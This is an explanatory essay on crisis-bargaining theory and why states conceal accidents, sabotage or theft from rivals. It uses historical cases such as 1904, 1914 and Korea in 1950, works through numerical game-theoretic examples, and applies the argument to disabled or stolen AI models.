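# Why states hide weaknesses from rivals: crisis bargaining, accidents and stolen AI models

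## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Crisis bargaining is negotiation between states that may go to war if they cannot agree. Political scientists who study it argue that each government knows things about its own forces and determination that its rival can only guess at, and that each can benefit when the other guesses wrong. This raises the question of whether a state weakened by an accident or a theft would tell its rival. A government might lose a submarine with its crew, find that saboteurs have wrecked its centrifuges, or learn that someone has copied its most capable AI model. The theory suggests that it would keep quiet or insist that little had happened. Governments often do keep quiet about such things, but they have several other reasons for doing so, and outsiders cannot easily tell which reason explains a particular silence.

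### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that foresee this destruction should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. The central puzzle in Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) is why states fight anyway. In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they go to war instead of agreeing, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 − $20 = $30 to each state. Neither should accept less than $30, but any split that gives each state between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting.

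The $30 is each side's *reservation value*, the worst settlement it would accept rather than fight. The settlements that both sides prefer to war make up the *bargaining range*, which exists because war would destroy $40 that they could otherwise share. The two sides' beliefs can eliminate this range. If each side felt certain of victory, each would expect $80 from war, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80.

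The general form needs only a few symbols. Let x be the share of the disputed thing that goes to state A, from 0 to 1, with the rest going to state B. Let p be the probability that A would win a war, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and to B, in the same units as x. A then expects p − cA from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − cB. A prefers a settlement to war when x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as saying that x is less than p + cB. The bargaining range is the interval between those limits:

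(p − cA, p + cB)

The range is cA + cB wide, so there is room for a deal whenever war has any cost. With p at 0.5 and both costs at 0.2, it runs from 0.3 to 0.7, as in the $100 example. This result assumes that the states don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the thing in dispute can be divided. Fearon thought truly indivisible issues were rare, since states can pay each other or bring other matters into the deal.

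In this model, a state can lack strength or will. Strength affects p, while will affects the cost terms because Fearon measures the cost of war relative to what the state stands to gain. A government that cares little about the issue therefore has a high c even if the fighting would do it little damage. An accident mainly affects p. Suppose an accident cuts A's chance of winning from 50 to 40 percent. A's reservation value falls from $30 to $20. B now expects $40 from war, so the most it would concede to A falls from $70 to $60. The bargaining range moves $10 in B's favour and stays as wide as before. B can take advantage of this only if it knows that the accident happened.

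### What a rival knows, and how it finds out

*Private information* is something one side knows about its own strength or willingness to fight that the other side does not. For example, before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japanese leaders knew much better than the Russians what their reformed and retrained army could do. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, and refused the compromises Japan offered.

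That is a case of hidden strength, and there is less evidence than the theory would suggest that leaders learn about each other's strength by bargaining. If they did, a rival's tough stance in a crisis should sometimes persuade a government that it had overrated its own chances in a war. Fearon wrote that he knew of no clear instance of this, though he found that leaders very commonly revise their view of a rival's resolve.

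*Resolve* is a state's willingness to accept the losses that fighting over the issue in dispute would bring. In July 1914, German leaders misjudged Britain's resolve to fight alongside France and Russia. In a 2019 talk, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer described resolve as the ability to stand firm while others back down, and stressed that nobody can observe it directly (summarised by the research company NSI in *Resolve in International Politics*, 2019). In an experiment reported in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2019), Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo found that ordinary citizens judging a state's resolve rely heavily on its capabilities, along with its stakes, signals and past actions. If leaders judge in the same way, a state that loses part of its forces will look less determined as well as less capable, which gives it another reason to hide the loss.

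The simplest way for a state to inform a rival is to tell it, but most such statements are *cheap talk*, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them and the listener cannot check them. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats against Serbia. The warning was accurate, but the German secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Berlin discounted it because Russia had reason to sound firm whatever it intended.

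A *costly signal* is an action that a weaker or less resolved state would be unwilling to copy. Mobilizing troops is the standard example, because it costs money and raises the danger of a war that a bluffing government would not want. Some claims don't need a costly signal, because the other side can verify them. In 1887, during hard negotiations with Russia, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador a copy of his secret treaty with Austria. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) uses the episode to argue that leaders have often found ways to reveal their capabilities credibly with little expense or risk. So a government that stays silent about its strength, or about a loss, may have been able to prove the truth and chosen not to.

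The *incentive to misrepresent* is the gain a state expects from making a rival believe something false about the state's own strength or resolve. It can lead a state to exaggerate its strength or to hide it. Coffey, in a 2011 review of *Why Leaders Lie* by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, lists Hitler's exaggeration of German military power in the 1930s alongside Israel's concealment of its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. A weakened state that pretends to be intact is exaggerating its strength, as Germany did, though it may do so just by staying silent.

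A *commitment problem* arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side would later have reason to break it. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. A commitment problem can lead to war even when the two sides have no secrets and understand each other perfectly. A review article, *Information, Uncertainty, and War* (2017), treats uncertainty and commitment as the two major causes of costly conflict in the bargaining literature. Powell (2006) complained in *War as a Commitment Problem* that most formal work had concentrated on information, which he thought often explained long wars poorly. Commitment matters to a state that has had an accident because its weakness may be temporary. Once it recovers it can demand more, and it cannot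 credibly promise a rival that it won't.

### Concealment, minimizing and delay

Suppose a fire destroys half the machines in a military computing centre. The government may keep the fire secret (*concealment*), admit the fire but understate the damage (*minimizing*), or give a full and honest account four months later, when new machines are running (*delay*). Even a report of a small fire shows a rival where to point its satellites. If the government delays, the rival learns of the weakness only after it has been repaired, so delay can protect a bargaining position almost as well as permanent secrecy, provided the damage is quick to repair.

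States can do all of this without lying. In *Why Leaders Lie*, Mearsheimer distinguishes lying (stating what one knows or suspects to be false) from concealment (withholding facts) and "spinning" (arranging true facts to one's advantage). Minimizing can be a lie or spin, depending on the wording. Mearsheimer expected to find statesmen lying to each other all the time, but he had to work hard to find cases, and he was especially surprised at how few showed a state bluffing in a bargaining situation. This result, his best known, counts against the idea that states routinely make false claims of strength to their rivals. It is much weaker evidence of how often they leave a rival uninformed, since he set out to explain lying and not deception in general. He also collected his cases to illustrate a theory and did not claim to have tested it systematically.

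### Two ways AI could weaken a state

A *disabling AI mishap* is an accident that temporarily deprives a state of AI systems that its military, cyber or research strength depends on. One example is a faulty update that corrupts the models behind a country's network defences. Another is the discovery that a model is unsafe to run, if the government then has to switch it off and has no replacement. An embarrassing failure that leaves the systems working does not count, and the same test applies to the AI incidents that companies disclosed in 2026.

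*Model weights* are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them can run the model. A *stolen model* is one whose weights have been copied without permission. The owner can still use its own copy but no longer has exclusive possession. The thief gains a new ability and can study the model for flaws at leisure. In the notation above, a mishap lowers p by making A weaker, while a theft lowers p by making B stronger.

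*Distillation* is training one model on another's outputs, which copies some of the original's abilities without taking its weights. The copier only needs to ask the model questions and collect the answers, which an ordinary customer can do, whereas a thief needs access to the weight files. A thief gets the complete model, while distillation produces an imitation whose quality depends on what its makers asked and how good their starting model was.

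Theft also differs from an accident such as a submarine sinking, which the owner usually learns about before the rival does. A rival that steals a model knows about the theft first, so the owner can hide only whether it has noticed.

### Other reasons to stay silent

Domestic blame is perhaps the most obvious competing explanation. An accident usually means that somebody in office made a mistake, and that person may want to hide it from voters, superiors or party colleagues whether or not a foreign rival is listening. Mearsheimer calls this an "ignoble cover-up", which Messer (2012), in a review of *Why Leaders Lie*, describes as lying to hide failures or unsuccessful policies. Mearsheimer leaves such cover-ups out of his analysis because they serve a few people and not the state, but this excludes many of the most likely cases of hidden accidents. He also finds that leaders seem more willing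 to lie to their publics than to other states, which is another reason to consider domestic motives first.

States can keep secrets out of habit, without deciding to hide a particular event. Armed forces and intelligence agencies routinely classify information about their equipment, and news of a loss may stay secret only because everything in that file is secret. This explanation overlaps with the bargaining explanation. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* uses formal models to show that states can have an incentive to keep each other guessing about their exact military capacity, even when this creates a risk of war. A habit of secrecy may therefore have begun as a bargaining strategy. But we can learn little about why a government hid one particular accident from a rule that hides good and bad news alike.

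A government may also want to protect its intelligence sources. Announcing that a foreign service has stolen something reveals that the government detected the theft, and perhaps how. Carnegie and Carson, in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that fear of exposing sources and methods often deters states from disclosing what they know about violations of international rules. Their argument concerns evidence about other countries' conduct, so it applies well to theft or sabotage but poorly to accidents.

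The last motive is to avoid pressure to retaliate. A government that publicly accuses a rival of sabotage will face demands at home to hit back. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on defence and foreign policy, has described how great powers act covertly against one another and keep one another's operations secret, because secrecy helps them control escalation. The victim and the attacker both know what happened, so the silence serves to keep the news from everyone else rather than to deceive the rival about the victim's strength.

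### Five questions for every case

A government can have several of these motives at once, and it seldom records why it said nothing. The following questions narrow down the possible motives, and they apply equally to a sunken submarine and a copied AI model.

1. **What did the state hide?** It may have hidden the event, the extent of the damage or only the timing. It also matters whether the secret was a weakness, since governments hide strengths as well and do so for different reasons.

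2. **From whom did it hide it?** A government that informs a rival's diplomats while keeping its own newspapers in the dark is not trying to mislead the rival. One that briefs its parliament in closed session may be.

3. **Did the rival already know?** Silence cannot mislead a rival that has the facts, although a state may not realize that its rival has them. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, recount how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's capabilities in the years before the Berlin crisis. American worry about a "missile gap" convinced him that the ruse had worked, and he raised tensions over the city. He backed down on learning that American policymakers did not believe him, a fact that they had deliberately leaked through NATO units they knew Soviet agents had penetrated. So the question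 has two parts: what the rival knew, and what the state thought it knew.

4. **Was a negotiation at stake?** The bargaining explanation is most persuasive when the two sides were dividing something at the time, such as territory or the terms of an arms treaty. It can stretch to a long rivalry without formal talks, because a state may want to deter challenges that nobody has yet made. But a motive that is present in every year of a rivalry cannot explain why the government spoke up about one accident and hid another.

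5. **What other motive could explain the silence?** If fear of blame at home would have produced the same silence with no rival in the picture, the case is weak evidence for the bargaining explanation, even where the silence happened to help the state abroad.

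## Why a weakened state pretends to be strong

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. If both expect to win, no settlement can satisfy both. Blainey blamed these conflicting expectations on nationalist fervour and leaders who surround themselves with yes-men. Fearon wanted an explanation that would hold even for leaders who reason well.

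He started from a standard idea in game theory, that rational people with the same information about an uncertain event should put the same odds on it. If two rational governments disagree about who would win a war, at least one of them must know something the other doesn't, perhaps about its weapons, its plans or what an ally will do.

Lack of information can't be the whole cause of a war. A government that knows its rival has secrets should distrust its own estimate. If the two sides pooled what they knew, they would reach a common estimate and could find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Since both would gain by sharing what they know, something must stop them from doing so.

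Fearon argues that rivals have reason to mislead each other because each wants good terms as well as peace. A state that looks strong or determined can expect more concessions and fewer challenges, so it has reason to exaggerate. But a state may also hide its strength to protect a surprise attack, or hide its willingness to fight to avoid being called the aggressor. Rivals know about these incentives and discount what they hear.

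### Why a denial carries no information

Fearon made this point with a simple model. State A chooses a demand, and state B either gives in or goes to war. A does not know how bad a war would be for B. Before A chooses, B can announce anything about its interests and intentions without penalty. Fearon proved that A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and that the risk of war is the same as if B could say nothing.

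Suppose some announcement did persuade A to demand less. B would then make that announcement whether it was determined or timid, so A would learn nothing from it and would have no reason to lower its demand.

The formal proof covers uncertainty about B's costs and excludes cases where A chooses at random among several demands. Fearon also noted that the conclusion could change if the two states expected similar disputes in future, since B might then protect a reputation for honesty. But the reasoning applies easily to accidents. If A demanded more from states that admitted to an accident, no state would admit to one, and A would have no reason to believe even truthful denials.

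### July 1914 and Japan in 1904

Fearon asked why German leaders in July 1914 did not simply ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. Part of his answer is that Berlin would not have believed the reply, since it had already dismissed Russia's warnings as bluster. The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, suspected that each side might misread the other in this way, and feared that France and Britain would back Russia as a "counterbluff" because they thought Germany was bluffing.

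Bethmann also had reason to hide Germany's secret endorsement of Austria's plan to crush Serbia. If he had revealed it, he would have made Germany look like the aggressor, lost support among the Social Democrats at home and turned British opinion against him. He therefore avoided asking London pointed questions about its intentions and pretended to go along with British proposals for a mediation conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

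The July crisis was mainly about willingness to fight. Fearon's example of hidden strength was the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russia had overrated its chances and made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan had a much better intelligence service and a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region. Most historians of the war think the Japanese government would have compromised, so it might have gained by correcting Russia's mistake. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan's boasts about the quality of its army, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan less likely to win.

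Japan was hiding an advantage, so this case explains why armed forces guard their plans but explains little about states that have lost strength. Fearon thought it plausible that the incentive to conceal capabilities leads to disagreements about relative power, but wrote that the logic had "not been worked out". The historical example is also open to dispute. *Information, Commitment, and the Russo‐Japanese War of 1904–1905* finds a commitment problem among the war's primary causes. It also argues that differences in what governments know can come from individual leaders, societies and government institutions as well as from deliberate misrepresentation. Some of Russia's overconfidence may therefore have persisted whatever Japan disclosed.

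### A hidden accident in numbers

The following example is invented, but its structure comes from Fearon's model. States A and B dispute something worth 1. A makes one final demand for a share of it, and B either accepts or fights. An accident may have disabled part of B's forces, and only B knows whether it did.

A would win a war with probability 0.5 if B is intact and 0.7 if B is disabled. Each side loses 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins. An intact B therefore expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 from fighting and accepts any demand up to 0.6. A disabled B expects only 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so it accepts any demand up to 0.8.

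If A could see B's condition, it would demand 0.6 from an intact B and 0.8 from a disabled one, and there would be no war. Since it can't, it has to rely on q, the probability it assigns to the accident. It has two sensible options:

- **Demand 0.6.** B accepts in either condition, and A gets 0.6 for certain.
- **Demand 0.8.** A disabled B accepts, which gives A 0.8. An intact B fights, which leaves A with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. On average A gets 0.8q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.4q.

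The larger demand pays better only when 0.4 + 0.4q is more than 0.6, which means when q is above 0.5.

| What A knows | A's demand | Intact B gets | Disabled B gets | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's true condition | 0.6 if intact, 0.8 if disabled | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Only q, which is below 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Only q, which is above 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4, by fighting | 0.2 | 1 − q |

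A disabled B never does better by revealing its accident, whatever the value of q. When A thinks an accident is unlikely, B can raise its share from 0.2 to 0.4 by hiding one, because A assumes B is probably healthy and bargains accordingly. When A thinks an accident is likely, it demands 0.8 whether or not B reveals one, so B's share is the same either way.

War becomes possible when q is above 0.5. If q is 0.6, for example, A demands 0.8, and there is a 0.4 chance that B is intact and fights. An intact B has no accident to hide, but it ends up at war because A cannot distinguish it from a disabled state, which would also say that all is well. So if some states hide their accidents, intact states may have to fight to prove that they are intact.

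An intact B receives 0.4 on average whether it fights or gives up 0.6 peacefully, so in this example only A loses from the unnecessary war, getting 0.4 where it could have had 0.6. This happens because a final demand lets A take the whole benefit of avoiding war. If the two sides shared that benefit, an intact B would lose from the war too. A has good reason to spend money on finding out B's condition, because at q = 0.6 knowing the truth would raise its average share from 0.64 to 0.72.

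### Hidden costs and hidden strength

The war in this example depends partly on A's right to make a final demand, so a different way of negotiating might have avoided it. *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey and Ramsay 2010) examines whether any negotiating procedure, including mediation and long exchanges of offers, could guarantee peace. It assumes only that the outcome is either a settlement or a war, and that each side can refuse a settlement that is worse for it than fighting. The paper uses a theorem called the revelation principle: any outcome of any such procedure can also come from a much simpler game in which each side reports its private information and has no reason to lie. To prove that no procedure can guarantee peace, it is therefore enough to prove that no game of this simpler kind can.

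Their results depend on what the states are uncertain about. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office knew a fair amount about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go, so it was mainly uncertain about resolve, or the costs of war relative to the stakes. Before the 1973 war, Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight, but they were uncertain about relative strength because they did not know how effectively its army would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

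When only the costs of war are uncertain, some procedure can always keep the peace. An arbitrator could propose a division that matches the known odds of victory. If each side has an even chance of winning, each gets half. Fighting would bring each side half minus its costs, so both accept, whatever those costs are. But a determined state gets no reward for its determination. Fey and Ramsay prove that more determined states can do better than less determined ones only if there is some risk of war.

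Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with because one side's hidden strength or weakness changes what both sides can expect from war. B's private dislike of war doesn't affect A's prospects in one, but B's hidden weakness makes those prospects better than they look. A settlement that is certain to prevent war has to satisfy each state even if it is as strong as it could be. A weaker state will claim to be that strong to get the same terms, so the settlement must offer the same terms however strong each state really is. This is possible only if war is costly enough.

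Fey and Ramsay express "costly enough" as a threshold. It equals the chance of victory that the strongest version of A would expect without knowing B's type, minus the chance of defeat that the strongest version of B would expect without knowing A's type. Some procedure guarantees peace if the two sides' combined costs of war are at least as large as this difference, but none does if they are smaller.

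The accident in the example creates uncertainty about strength, because it lowers B's chance of winning and raises A's by the same amount. A's average chance of victory is 0.5 + 0.2q, and an intact B's chance of defeat is 0.5, so the threshold is 0.2q. The combined costs of war are 0.2, which is never less than 0.2q, so a peaceful procedure exists for every value of q. For example, an arbitrator could award A 0.6, which an intact B would tolerate and A would prefer to fighting a B of unknown condition. The war at q = 0.6 was therefore avoidable. A risked it because it could demand more than an arbitrator would have awarded.

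Suppose instead that the accident is worse, so that A would win with probability 0.9 against a disabled B, and everything else stays the same. The threshold becomes 0.4q, or 0.24 when q is 0.6, which is more than the combined costs. A now expects 0.64 from fighting a B of unknown condition, while an intact B still refuses to give up more than 0.6. So no mediator or sequence of offers can guarantee peace unless an outsider adds to what the two states are dividing. Fey and Ramsay calculate the smallest subsidy that would be enough, which here is 0.04.

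Any procedure that always keeps the peace must give a disabled B the same terms, on average, as an intact one, which is awkward for anyone who wants states to be open about accidents. If a disabled B got worse terms, it would pretend to be intact, and nothing in the procedure would punish the pretence.

### How much depends on the final demand

Real negotiators usually make more than one offer. In *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?*, Fey and Kenkel (2019) study negotiations in which only one side has private information, as in the accident example. They prove that, for a wide range of procedures, a complicated negotiation has the same risk of war and the same division of benefits as some take-it-or-leave-it offer. All versions of the informed state that settle must get the same terms, because otherwise those with the worse deal would imitate those with the better one. If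 some versions fight, they are the strongest. Fey and Kenkel also tested the idea on historical crises and found no statistically significant link between issuing an ultimatum and the outbreak of war.

Their proof does not specify whether a given negotiation will resemble the aggressive ultimatum, which demands 0.8, or the mild one, which demands 0.6. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, found that a dispute can end peacefully through offers and counteroffers if the dissatisfied state is not too impatient. In that outcome, strong and weak versions of the informed state behave identically and get the same terms. Their model concerns hidden costs, but if something similar holds for accidents, more patient bargaining would protect healthy states from war and still reward a disabled state for hiding its weakness. The claim that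 states have a motive to conceal therefore seems more robust than the prediction that concealment leads to war.

Longer bargaining may also make a state's statements somewhat informative. Trager (2024), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, studies a model close to Fearon's in which both sides share the benefit of avoiding war. In that model, a high demand can convince a rival that a state is ready to fight for better terms, even though making the demand carries no penalty. This limits Fearon's cheap-talk result, at least for resolve.

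A more basic problem is that A may be unable to stick to a final demand. If B refuses to give up 0.8, A learns that B is intact. A would then do better to settle for 0.6 than to fight for an expected 0.4, so it would want to withdraw the ultimatum. But a disabled B that expected this would also refuse, so refusal would no longer show that B was intact. Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, point out that much of the formal work on crises assumes strong commitment, even though scholars of international security generally doubt that anyone can enforce agreements between states.

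### Governments that don't know their own condition

The example treats B as a single decision-maker that knows its own condition. Fearon openly made the same simplification. He thought domestic politics mattered a great deal in practice, but wanted to establish first what could happen between rational, unified states.

This assumption is especially doubtful after an accident, because the people who first learn of one often have the most to lose from reporting it. Davis (2021), in an early draft titled *War as an Internal Information Problem*, models a state that has imperfect information about itself because the people who decide on war are separate from the government agencies and other actors below them. Suppose that a military agency in B hides the accident from B's leaders. They believe that B is intact and refuse any demand above 0.6. If A puts q at 0.6 and does not suspect that B's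 leaders are uninformed, it demands 0.8, and war follows whether or not the accident took place. When B's leaders knew its true condition, only an intact B would have fought.

The rival is misled in this case too, but only as a side effect of the agency protecting itself from its superiors. An outside observer would see the same silence as in the original example, where leaders hid the accident to get a better deal.

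### Accidents that a rival can see, or a state can rule out

So far A has had no evidence about the accident. Suppose its satellites and spies detect half of all accidents and never raise a false alarm. If A starts with q at 0.6 and detects nothing, undetected accidents account for 0.3 of the total probability and a healthy B for 0.4, so the chance that B is disabled falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. That is below 0.5, so A demands only 0.6. When A does detect an accident, it demands 0.8, and the disabled B accepts. Mediocre intelligence has removed the risk of war in this example. A disabled B that escapes detection still keeps its 0.4, and does better than before because A now takes the lack of evidence as a sign of health.

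Concealment also depends on whether an intact state can prove its condition, as Bismarck proved the terms of his treaty by showing the text. Under a final demand, an intact B gets 0.4 with or without proof, so even a small drawback to opening its bases to inspectors would deter it. But if the two sides would split the benefit of peace evenly, an intact B that proved its condition would get 0.5, while a B known to be disabled would get 0.3. Intact states would then want inspections, A would come to suspect any state that refused one, and a disabled B could no longer hide by saying nothing. Concealment therefore works best for accidents in systems that even intact states are unwilling to show.

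## What changes the incentive: surprise, countermeasures and recovery time

In the accident example, B cares only about the settlement, and it gets better terms by looking strong. A government that thinks war is likely also has to consider how well its rival will prepare. Looking strong may lead the rival to prepare better, so the government may prefer to look weak.

### Feigning weakness

In late September 1950, American leaders had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel, which divided North from South Korea, or unify the country by force. The main uncertainty was whether China would intervene. China had issued warnings, but through its own media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. It had not mobilized its economy, prepared Beijing for air raids or sent large forces across the Yalu River, and Washington concluded that the risk was negligible. In late November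 the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid by day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when aircraft passed overhead. General MacArthur launched what he expected to be the final offensive on 24 November, and a mass Chinese counter-attack shattered it.

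China's decision to hide its army is puzzling if it wanted to keep the Americans out of North Korea, because the army might have deterred them. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* explains the secrecy with an ultimatum game. A challenger, which alone knows whether it is strong or weak, demands a share of the disputed thing, and its rival either accepts or fights. A rival that refuses also decides whether to pay for extra forces before the war begins. Slantchev assumes that these forces are worth paying for against a strong challenger but not against a weak one. A strong challenger therefore wants its rival to believe it is strong while they bargain and weak if they fight.

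The following numbers are invented to show how his game works. War costs each side 0.1, and extra forces cost the rival another 0.1.

| Challenger | Chance of winning if the rival does not arm | Chance of winning if the rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Weak | 0.20 | 0.15 |

With these numbers, the rival arms only if it thinks there is more than a 0.2 chance that the challenger is strong. The game has an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of behaviour that neither side can improve on by changing its own part, in which a strong challenger chooses between two demands:

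- **Demand 0.80.** Only a strong state would dare to ask for this much, so the rival arms if it refuses, which it does nine times in ten. War against a prepared rival is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. The average is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53.
- **Demand 0.44, as a weak state would.** The rival refuses one time in four and fights unprepared. War is then worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the average is 0.75 × 0.44 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.53.

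A strong challenger expects to gain equally from either demand, so it sometimes makes one and sometimes the other. If the rival initially thought strength and weakness were equally likely, a strong challenger would feign weakness a quarter of the time. If it did so more often, the rival would become suspicious enough to arm against modest demands.

For the same reason, a larger reward for surprise leads to less deception. A rival that would suffer badly from being unprepared arms on a slight suspicion, which leaves fewer chances to fool it. Feints become more common when arming is expensive for the rival, or when the rival already thinks the challenger is probably weak. (One sentence in the article has this last effect the wrong way round, but the formula is clear.)

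China's choices in 1950 resembled those of the strong challenger. An open mobilization might have stopped the Americans at the 38th parallel, but it would have exposed Chinese troops to much stronger air power and given Washington time to prepare. China made a more modest demand, saying at one point that South Korean troops could cross if American troops did not.

The case is open to other readings. Slantchev thought that by the time Mao decided to intervene, the United States may have been impossible to deter without open Soviet support. Some scholars argue that China's threats were credible and Washington wrongly dismissed them, while others say that China wanted to fight. If war was already certain, ordinary military caution is enough to explain the secrecy.

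China was hiding a strength, but the model also applies to a state that has had an accident. If B does not show its strength, A cannot safely conclude that B is disabled, because a strong B might be keeping quiet on purpose. This doubt helps a weak state. In the example, the rival will concede 0.44 to a challenger that looks weak, but would concede at most 0.30 if strong states never feigned weakness. Even after allowing for the risk of war, a weak challenger gets about 0.36 on average when its rival has to worry about feints. So looking weak harms B less if A suspects a trap.

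### Staying quiet so that a rival does not prepare

A state can also put a rival on guard by saying that it is willing to fight. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, models a state that wants to stop another from doing something, such as occupying territory. The first state can threaten war, using only cheap talk, or say nothing. The other state then decides whether to go ahead and whether to prepare for war, after which either side may attack.

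If the target's preparations make no difference, threats have no influence, which agrees with Fearon's result on cheap talk. If preparations work, a threat can have influence because it is dangerous to make. A less determined state may not want to risk provoking an arms build-up, a hostile alliance or a first strike, so making a threat reveals something about a state's resolve. In Trager's numerical example, the target initially sees a 14 percent chance that its opponent would fight over the issue. After a threat, the target raises that estimate to 31 percent and backs down 66 percent of the time. After silence, it lowers the estimate to zero and never backs down.

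Silence becomes less reassuring when the threatening state expects the target to resist. In another version of the example, a threat raises the target's estimate from 14 to 49 percent, but silence lowers it only to 13 percent. Silence has so little effect because the most determined states also give no warning. They expect a threat to make the target prepare, so they behave like states that don't care much about the issue, and then attack. Some of the resulting wars are "diplomatically avoidable", because the target would have given way if it had known the other side was serious.

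Trager illustrates this with Israel's 1981 air strike on the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq. If Israel had threatened the strike, Iraq would probably have readied its air defences and kept building the reactor. Trager uses the example to explain the model and gives no evidence of how Israeli leaders reasoned.

The theory of hidden accidents needs adjusting to account for this. A disabled state could try to cover its weakness with threats, but if its rival believes them and arms, the state faces a better-prepared enemy while having fewer forces of its own. It therefore usually has more reason to say nothing than to boast, which may help explain why Mearsheimer found so few governments bluffing about their strength.

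### Why a rival may distrust an admission of weakness

When the two sides bargain only once and surprise doesn't matter, A can safely believe B if it admits to an accident. An intact B would gain nothing by lying, because A would respond by demanding more. But if A also responds by sending troops home or moving its best forces to another border, a false admission helps an intact B that is planning an attack, so A has to consider that the admission may be false. Trager similarly concludes that even a peaceful state can struggle to convince other states of its intentions, because they know that a rival may hide its resolve before attacking.

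Distrust of this kind makes an honest admission less risky but also less useful. If A doubts that B is disabled, A has less reason to raise its demands, but it will also ignore B's request for patience or help. B can sometimes prove its claim by showing the damage, though inspection may expose other secrets. *Dual Use Deception* argues this about technologies closely integrated into a country's armed forces.

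B may also have more than one rival. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with two enemies. The first would attack if the country were weak, and the second would strike first if the country were building up a strong force. The country sometimes does best by leaving both uncertain, depending on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is. Such a country might refuse to comment on a reported accident even if nothing had happened, because a convincing denial would deter the first enemy but alarm the second.

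### When states reveal a secret capability

Submarines that carry nuclear missiles are valuable largely because an enemy can't find them. In the 1960s the United States tracked the Soviet Union's missile submarines very successfully, but it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter or find some other countermeasure. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the Soviets did take countermeasures. According to Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the United States took years to recover some of the tracking ability it lost.

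A clandestine capability is one that depends on secrecy to be effective. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a method of disabling missiles may fail as soon as the enemy repairs the flaw it exploits. Keeping such a method secret has a political drawback, because it cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that a state in a long peacetime rivalry is more likely to signal a secret capability if it could potentially duplicate it and if it doubts that its adversary can respond with countermeasures. They call these two variables the uniqueness of the capability and the expected responsiveness of the adversary.

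Their earlier essay gives an example from each end of the scale. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called CANOPY WING that could interfere with Soviet military command systems. The Soviets could have fixed the vulnerabilities fairly easily, so Washington had good reason to keep the programme secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence radio traffic. The interception method was useful but not unique, and it would have been expensive for the Soviets to change their communications. The disclosure also gave the administration a chance to show that the Soviet account of the shooting was false.

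Green and Long's main historical test in the 2020 article is American anti-submarine warfare during the Cold War, which they say confirms their predictions. Other sources show that the United States became more open about its aims. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that American statements since 1970 would lead a reasonable analyst to expect attacks on Soviet missile submarines (SSBNs). An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute (1985) openly discussed how best to threaten these submarines in their "bastions", the defended waters close to home. The navy made that mission public in January 1986 as part of its Maritime Strategy.

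The timing of that announcement fits the second variable less well. In *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, an interview published by the maritime security group CIMSEC, Dismukes calls the timing "perhaps ironic" because the Soviets were introducing attack submarines nearly as quiet as American ones. By then there was little doubt that they could respond. But the US Navy could announce that it intended to hunt missile submarines without explaining how it found them.

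Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, makes a general objection to treating the choice as either concealment or revelation. A navy can reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance while hiding the missile's technical details. Green and Long had allowed for something similar in 2017, describing how the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked while feeding them false information about how they worked. A 1988 CIA assessment found no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth.

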